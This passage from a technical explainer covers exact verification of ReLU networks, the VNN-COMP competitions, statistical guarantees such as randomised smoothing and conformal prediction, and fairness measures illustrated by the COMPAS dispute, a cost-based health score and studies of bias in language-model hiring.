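6. Repeat from step 3 until no parts remain or the time runs out.

If the claim had been that y is always above 1, the verifier would have refuted it in the first case. The bound there is lowest at (1, −1), where the network outputs 0.5.

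The verifier can also split on inputs. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0, linear bounds give y ≥ 1.17 for the lower half and y ≥ −0.17 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half again at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so the verifier can prove the property with three slices. This method suits networks with few inputs. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

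### Why the worst case is exponential

Splitting on units always finishes in principle, because n undecided units have at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. For each combination the network is a linear function, so a linear-programming solver can calculate its exact minimum. But 20 undecided units allow about a million combinations and 40 allow about a trillion, so branch and bound is practical only when it can discard most of them in large groups.

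There is good reason to doubt that any method can avoid this growth on every problem, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace this result to the paper that introduced Reluplex, which translated a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause.

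A short translation turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a ReLU network, with true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause "A or not B or C" is false and 0 if it is true. If the network adds up one such unit per clause, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the total 0. To exclude in-between values such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable. For a between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only when a is 0 or 1, so the specification requires the second output to be 0. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with the thousands of other problems that computer scientists have shown to be equally hard.

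However, the worst case isn't necessarily typical. The field's yearly competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10³⁰ combinations of values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven ranked tools solved all 100.

### Satisfiability solvers and integer programs

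Before verifiers combined bound propagation with splitting, researchers used general-purpose solvers. Reluplex, from 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily wrong, such as 0.5 for an input of −1. It then repairs these errors one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only if its error keeps recurring. Its successor, Marabou, can also minimise the total error over all ReLUs.

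Mixed-integer programming takes a different route to the same cases. It describes each undecided ReLU, with input z between l and u and output h, using an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If a is 0, the third condition becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0, and z cannot be positive. The four conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

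An integer-programming solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the conditions then gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the same upper line that bound propagation uses. The solver later splits on the unit by fixing a at 0 or 1. Integer programming is thus also a form of branch and bound that solves a linear program for each case.

The encoding works much better if the limits l and u are tight. At z = 0, the upper line has a height of 1 with limits of −2 and 2, but 50 with limits of −100 and 100, and the solver has to split far more often with the wider limits. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses an integer-programming solver, but tightens the limits with α-CROWN first.

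### Reducing the number of cases

Solving a linear program for every case is slow. β-CROWN instead includes each case's condition in bound propagation. Suppose we want an upper limit on y in the case where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. There, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and h₂ is at least 0, so y ≤ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂). Over the whole square, this limit reaches a maximum of 4.5 at (−1, −1), which is outside the case. β-CROWN adds β(x₁ + x₂) to the limit. For any β ≥ 0, this term cannot be negative within the case, so the limit stays valid. Setting β to 1 cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 2.5, which is exact. In a real network, β-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust one β for each split, along with the α slopes.

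All of this is matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. The library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. In the tests by Chiu and colleagues described earlier, β-CROWN proved robustness for 25 times as many pictures as α-CROWN, which does not split into cases.

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real output of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. The joint limit h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 from the previous section is an example. The verifier has to find such inequalities before it can use them, and one way is to derive them from cases it has already settled.

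NeuralSAT uses settled cases in a similar way, through clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. If a verifier shows that no counterexample can have units 5 and 9 both active, NeuralSAT records the clause "not both 5 and 9" and skips every later case that violates it. In a network with 22 undecided units, this clause removes a quarter of the four million combinations. The same fact can also serve as a cutting plane, a₅ + a₉ ≤ 1, where a₅ and a₉ are the zero-or-one variables from the integer encoding.

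*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear bounds to shrink the set of inputs that still needs checking. The linear bound in the example was y ≥ 0.5 − x₁. A counterexample would have y ≤ 0, so it could exist only where x₁ is at least 0.5, and the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. New linear bounds over the remaining strip give y ≥ 0.1, which again proves the property without a split. Clip-and-Verify became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025. The team says in the competition report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time when verifying functions that show a controlled machine is stable. The team gives this as one example of a hard problem, so the reductions may be smaller elsewhere.

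The choice of what to split also affects how many cases the verifier must check. Cutting x₁ at 0 settled half of the example, with a bound of 1.17. Cutting x₂ at 0 instead leaves both halves with a bound of −0.17, and the verifier then needs four slices instead of three. Most verifiers choose a split using a quick estimate. Lookahead branching tries several candidate splits, bounds the resulting cases, and keeps the split that makes the most progress. The trial runs take time, but they can also reveal facts that help in later cases. In experiments, adding lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN gave consistent speed-ups and solved up to 57% more problems.

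### The verification competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points regardless of speed, as long as it arrives within the time limit. Running out of time or returning "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

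In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and the extended track had another nine. The organisers presented the 2026 results in July. That edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems, six extended benchmarks and 13 ranked tools. The table shows the regular-track results for the tools ranked in 2025 and the highest-placed newcomer.

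| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Problems solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 78% |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 59% |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 53% |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 41% |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 17% |

Some tools did not attempt every benchmark, which lowers their share. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places in 2025 if the organisers had allowed for tiny rounding errors when checking counterexamples.

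α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, but other entrants contributed benchmarks too, and α,β-CROWN did well on those. A more practical concern is tuning. Teams may choose settings for their own tools, and a developer without that expertise may get worse results. NeuralSAT needs no tuning, which makes its 78% easier to reproduce on a new problem.

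Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was largely the work of an AI model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described here, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists no incorrect results for it. A competitive verifier evidently no longer takes a specialised team years to build.

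Another entrant, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a baseline that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while the three best tools proved all 139 that are true. On one set of image classifiers, some trained for easier verification and others with ordinary methods, it proved 21 properties and the best tools proved only 25. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. It solved 46% of the problems overall, which suggests that a developer should try plain bounds before a more elaborate verifier.

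### What "scale" means

Exact methods have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks with Reluplex, some properties took days and some runs never finished. The leading tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. However, these networks are small, with 300 hidden units and five inputs. The next table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved on several benchmarks of different sizes. The organisers change some problems from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

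| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Remaining life of bearings | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85% | 84% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 65% | 80% |

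The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the image generators have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs that vary, each over a small range, and α,β-CROWN solves nearly all of these problems. Another benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero.

The number of undecided units matters more. The program ReluSplitter makes test problems harder by rewriting a network so that it has more undecided units but still computes the same function. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) equals z and needs no split. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its units are undecided.

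The size of the input set has a similar effect, since a wider range of inputs leaves more units undecided. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 specifications range from allowing a change to one pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. A proof for one pixel does not cover an attacker who can alter the whole picture, so a network with 138 million parameters can be "verified" and still have only a very weak guarantee.

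Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to bound because they multiply varying quantities together and use functions that are not piecewise linear. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, while large language models can have more than a million times as many parameters. The two transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and their specifications allow each pixel value to change by just 1/255.

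Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take too long to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts, while a wider version had 60.3% and 14.3%. If both networks are robust on every picture that timed out, the true figures are 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be the more robust one.

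For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these problems, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck solved 33.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Verifiers can also run out of memory on large networks, because standard bound propagation keeps all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two remedies in 2026, both adapted from methods for training large models.

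Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the bound calculations between GPUs. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, using two GPUs cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the method falls back on intervals for some hidden layers to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. On one six-layer digit classifier, this moved the final bounds by more than 700. The bounds were still valid, but far too loose to prove anything useful.

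Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights across GPUs. The GPUs reassemble each layer's weights just before using them and delete the full copy right after. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, and the method completed a proof for one of the competition's larger image classifiers.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used only two GPUs, so their results don't show how well either method works with many more. They also found that, once the verifier starts splitting, the α slopes take up more memory than the weights, because each case needs slopes for its undecided units. Dividing the weights doesn't reduce the memory used by the slopes.

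Extra GPUs can also work on different cases in parallel, but at worst each additional undecided unit doubles the number of cases. A thousand times as much hardware would then handle only about ten more undecided units in the same time. Better bounds and better choices of split can help far more. For networks where exact analysis is out of reach, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

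## Statistical guarantees for models too large to prove

When no verifier can finish checking a model, a developer can still get a guarantee by running the model on random samples. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. If the guarantee is about randomly chosen inputs, an attacker can get around it by choosing different ones, but an attacker gains nothing if the only randomness is in the tester's own draws.

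### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose robustness is easier to measure. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise on each input value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust this vote is. Let p be the probability, above one half, that the original model gives the winning answer on a random noisy copy. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer after any change to the input whose total length is less than

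R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of its area to the left.

Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The tester knows only how the votes split, so the proof must assume the worst arrangement of the model's answers, in which a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates the original answer from the others. If p, the original answer's share of the votes, is 0.9931, the boundary is 2.46 standard deviations from the input. A change that reaches the boundary centres the cloud on it and ties the vote, while any shorter change leaves the original answer with a majority. The proof does not depend on the network's structure, so it works for networks of any size.

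The true p is unknown, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and a fresh, larger set to find a lower limit on p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,000 fresh copies all give that answer. The chance of this is p¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when p = 0.9931. With 99.9% confidence, p is therefore at least 0.9931, and R is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If only 900 copies agree, the lower limit drops to about 0.87 and R to about 0.56. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

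The 99.9% refers to the random noise that the tester draws. The procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of certifying too large a radius. If the radius is correct, no change to the input within it alters the majority answer, even if the attacker knows all the model's weights.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies. But in the example, doubling the copies from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut the error rate to one in a million at the same radius, provided they were unanimous.

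### What the vote costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 copies of it. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 pictures. Extra copies also extend the radius slowly. In the example, 100,000 unanimous copies would raise it only from 1.23 to 1.91.

Everyday predictions need fewer copies because they don't require a radius. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a change of length r can lower the winning share from p to as little as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 93% of the vote, but one of length 1.2 may leave it with barely more than half.

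The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that classifier but deploys the original model has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) points out that the method therefore can't be used where outputs must match the original model's, as in physics simulations.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing the model near each input with a linear approximation. It reports 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a setting where an earlier method reached 29%. Some of that gain may come from the approximation, since the real network may behave differently.

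### Results on ImageNet

A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the noise also hides details the model uses. In the 2019 experiments, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures because they weren't trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead put a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The diffusion model can estimate the noise incorrectly and produce a picture unlike the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues search for noise that leads to pictures that are especially hard to classify, and train the classifier on those pictures. Their denoiser has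 552 million parameters and their classifier 87 million, far too many for exact verifiers to handle when the whole picture can change.

| Total length of the change | Trained on noise (2019) | Denoiser (2022) | Denoiser and harder training (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

These are certified accuracies with the best σ for each row, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their figures have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The results show clear progress since 2019 but no clear advantage over the 2022 method. On CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser still do better for small changes.

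The guarantee is weak when an attacker may change every pixel a little. An ImageNet picture typically enters the model as 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 4/255, the limit that RobustBench uses, produces a change with a total length of 6.1. Even a radius of 3.0 covers such changes only up to about 2/255 per number. Cohen and colleagues proved that the votes alone can't justify a guarantee outside the ball of radius R. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that other kinds of noise certify other shapes of change. Developers should check that the certificate and the attack use the same measure. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, compares certificates for total length with attacks that limit the change to each input, and acknowledges that the certificates don't cover all those attacks.

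### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output without examining the model's structure. Suppose a network predicts the remaining life of bearings, and the developer has records of 19 worn-out bearings that the network did not train on. The developer calculates a score for each one, here the size of the prediction error in hours, and sorts the scores.

If a twentieth bearing comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 known scores is therefore 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th smallest score is 14 hours and the network predicts 100 hours for the new bearing, the developer can report a range of 86 to 114 hours with 90% coverage. In general, with m calibration scores and an allowed miss rate ε, the developer uses the score at rank (m +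 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the 19 calibration bearings and the new one. An unlucky set of 19 will give a range that covers fewer new bearings, and there is about a one in 12 chance that the true coverage is below 80%. The figure is also an average over different kinds of input. DEEL's *Theory overview*, part of the documentation for a conformal prediction library, warns that coverage may be too low in some regions and too high in others. For example, the ranges could be right for every bearing from nine factories and wrong for every bearing from a tenth.

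Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities (Paul and Schaffer, 2024, *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*). A new type of sensor or an attacker breaks this assumption. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses neural network verifiers to restore coverage under limited attacks, but the verifiers' limits on model size presumably apply here too.

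*RRISE* uses conformal prediction to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. It trains a second network to predict the votes, then calibrates the predictions to get radii that hold with high probability. That probability depends partly on which inputs arrive, so an attacker may be able to look for inputs whose predicted radius is too large.

### Estimating a large network's output range

The verifier NNV uses conformal prediction when a network is too large for its exact methods. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the procedure. The developer first chooses how to sample the input set, for instance by changing each pixel by a random amount up to 1/255. NNV then does the following:

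1. Run the network on sampled inputs and build a simpler model, called a surrogate, whose full output range it can calculate.
2. Draw fresh inputs and record the largest gap between the two models' outputs for each input, after scaling each output.
3. Sort these gaps and choose one near the top, such as the second largest.
4. Widen the surrogate's output range by that gap, and check the specification against the result.

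Because each score is the largest gap over all outputs, one guarantee covers every output. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures. They checked three randomly chosen properties, using 9,230 calibration samples for each, and all three passed in 111 to 132 seconds. With 99.9% confidence over the draw of calibration samples, at least 99.9% of inputs sampled in the same way produce outputs inside the range. NNV still returns "unsat", although the remaining inputs may include a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's team also used the method on larger networks in the 2025 competition. Some of NNV's results there may therefore not be proofs.

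A poor surrogate makes the range too wide. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate that needs no training. Suppose a network has one output, which lies between 2 and 5 on 4,000 sampled inputs. The surrogate returns the network's output but cuts it off at 2 and 5, so its range is already known. The method then measures how far the network's output falls outside that range on each of 8,000 fresh inputs. If the second-largest distance is 0.1, the final range is 1.9 to 5.1. For networks with many outputs, the method compresses the outputs to fewer numbers, then uses the smallest convex region that contains the sampled outputs.

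This method was also applied to networks that label every pixel of an image. One has 12.5 million parameters and gives 12 scores for each of 691,200 pixels in a street scene. The analysis took 18 minutes on average and gave 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence.

### Estimating how often a property fails

The developer may instead want to know how often a property fails. This requires a distribution of inputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this distribution the operational profile. The developer draws n independent inputs from it, counts the failures and calculates a binomial confidence interval for the failure rate. With no failures, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is the 3/n rule. With three failures in 10,000 trials, it is at most 0.078% with 95% confidence.

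Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against using conformal prediction for this purpose. Suppose 30% of a system's runs end in a crash, and a developer wants to show that at most 10% do. A conformal method with two calibration runs might predict "safe or crash" for the next run if both calibration runs crashed, and "safe" otherwise. The first prediction is always right but useless, and the method makes it 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, it predicts "safe", which is right for only 70% of runs. The conformal theorem guarantees only that at least 1% of pairs of calibration runs will lead to a prediction that is right at least 90% of the time. The useless predictions are enough to satisfy this guarantee, so the theorem gives no limit on the crash rate. Coppola and Mazo identify three papers on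 control systems that made this mistake.

Counting failures in random samples takes too many trials when failures are very rare. Bensalem and colleagues list multi-level splitting as one alternative, which approaches the failure in stages. It keeps the tenth of the sampled inputs that come closest to failing, generates more inputs at least as close, and repeats. If it reaches a failure after nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. However, Cohen and colleagues decided against using a faster sampling method because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

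Bensalem and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that a system will never fail, because its environment is uncertain. Their reasoning is convincing for a car on a public road, but less so for a small network with a few well-defined inputs, where proofs already work.

### Comparison with proofs

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
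| Proof | Every input in the stated set | The verifier is sound | Use an input outside the set |
| Randomised smoothing | Every change within the certified radius, with a small chance that the radius is wrong | The developer ships the smoothed classifier | Make a longer change, or force an abstention |
| Conformal output range | At least a stated share of the sampled inputs, with stated confidence | New inputs arrive in the same way as the samples | Choose an input whose output lies outside the range |
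| Estimated failure rate | The average over a distribution, with stated confidence | Real inputs follow that distribution | Find one failing input and use it every time |

Random sampling can miss a deliberate attack on the linear model with 10,000 inputs from the section on attacks. If each input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, a conformal analysis with thousands of samples would put the model's total between roughly 0.76 and 0.84, and the failure count would be zero. The deliberate attack, with moves of the same size, lowers the total from 0.8 to −0.2 and changes the answer. A smoothing certificate would not cover this attack, because the attack has a total length of 1.0 and smoothing could certify this model only for lengths below 0.8.

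## Checking a model for unfair treatment

A lending model can be provably robust to small changes in its input and still refuse women whom it would approve if they were men. To check for this, a developer has to define fair treatment, and the usual definitions conflict.

### How unfairness gets in

A model learns from labels, the recorded answers in its training data. These may be past decisions by biased people, such as the loan officers mentioned earlier. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) tested how much a few labels can affect a network's decisions. Using four datasets, on reoffending, credit, bank marketing and income, they changed at most 0.1% of the labels and retrained the network. By choosing the labels carefully, they could reverse the decision for 9% to 22% of the 200 people they tested in each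 dataset, sometimes by changing only one label. This shows that decisions can depend on very few labels, but not that those labels were biased.

The training data may also contain too few people from some group. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a model that is 95% accurate for everyone else and 60% accurate for that group still has an overall accuracy of 94.3%.

Deleting a protected attribute such as sex or race from the inputs often doesn't help, because other inputs can be proxies that carry much of the same information, as a postcode can for race. Inputs can also be proxies for disadvantages that no one recorded. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries. These are irrelevant to strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work worse for people who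 rarely do.

Finally, the developer may train the model to predict the wrong thing.

### A health score that predicted cost

Large US health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

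The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its designers had used as a stand-in for need. US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. In this hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

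*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites the case to show that an algorithm can perpetuate disparities without using race explicitly. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a standard validation check would have missed the problem because it would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. A comparison with a different outcome, the number of chronic conditions, exposed the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the figures come from one algorithm at one medical centre. However, any score that predicts cost could have the same fault wherever access to care is unequal.

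### Language models that screen job applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of applications for real US jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other typical of White Americans. The model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. In 953 of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, invited only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 it invited only the one with the Black name. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters had found almost the same gap, 2.1 points, among human recruiters in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies.

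Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. A model can have a small average gap and still respond to names. Even the most consistent of the newer models treated the two applicants differently in 547 pairs, or 2.3%.

The direction of the bias can depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a suitable salary from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. On average, the models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

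The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in a few descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Keita and colleagues tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles each. Switching from the female to the male phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while switching the name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. An employer who hid the names would therefore remove only part of the gap. Some of the phrases' effect may be legitimate, since a technical lead and a people manager can do different jobs, and this ambiguity is typical of proxies.

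*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence.

### Four group measures and why they conflict

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal between groups. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants its model predicts will default. The share of applicants who would default, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

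| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate (share of defaulters flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of reliable payers flagged) | 20% | 5% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four measures of fairness. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and this model fails. Predictive parity requires equal precision for both groups, and the model passes. Error rate balance requires equal detection rates and equal false-positive rates, and the model fails because a reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Calibration applies to models that give a score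 instead of a yes or no, and requires each score to correspond to the same probability of default in both groups.

Better training can't remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, D the detection rate and V the precision. The model correctly flags a share pD of the group. Since a share V of all flags is correct, the wrong flags make up pD(1 − V)/V of the group. Dividing by the share of reliable payers, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

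F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If both groups have the same V and D, they can have the same F only if they also have the same p. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly (V = 1) and a model that detects no one (D = 0).

Statistical parity also conflicts with error rate balance when groups default at different rates. If a share p of a group defaults, and the model flags a share D of defaulters and a share F of reliable payers, it flags a share pD + (1 − p)F of the group. If D and F are the same in both groups but p differs, the flagged shares can be equal only if D equals F, which means the model flags defaulters no more often than reliable payers.

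The developer therefore has to choose which measure to give up. Reducing group A's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping the precision at 80% would mean detecting only 20% of group A's defaulters instead of 80%. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better in some cases to give up equal precision, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group. But two applicants who differ only in their group could then receive different decisions despite having the same score.

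### The COMPAS dispute

US courts have used a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated.

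Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and showed that ProPublica was right about error rates and Northpointe was right about precision. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The formula implies that even if COMPAS had the same precision and detection rate for both groups, its false-positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

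Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

Which measure to use should depend on what happens to the people the model flags. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone rated high-risk, and the false-positive rate is 20% for one group and 5% for another. People in the first group who would not have reoffended then serve, on average, 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more than such people in the second. This is a strong reason to care about false positives in sentencing. In the hospital's programme, a flag brought extra help, so the people harmed were the sick patients the score missed. The law may also limit the choice.

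All these figures depend on labels that may be biased. The data record who was caught reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates, precision and error rates are all wrong, and a fairness check that uses them may be misleading.

### Individual fairness as a question about two copies

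Individual fairness compares people instead of averages. In the strict form that most verifiers use, two people who differ only in protected attributes must receive the same decision. If p and p′ are any two values of the protected attributes and n is everything else about a person, the specification is

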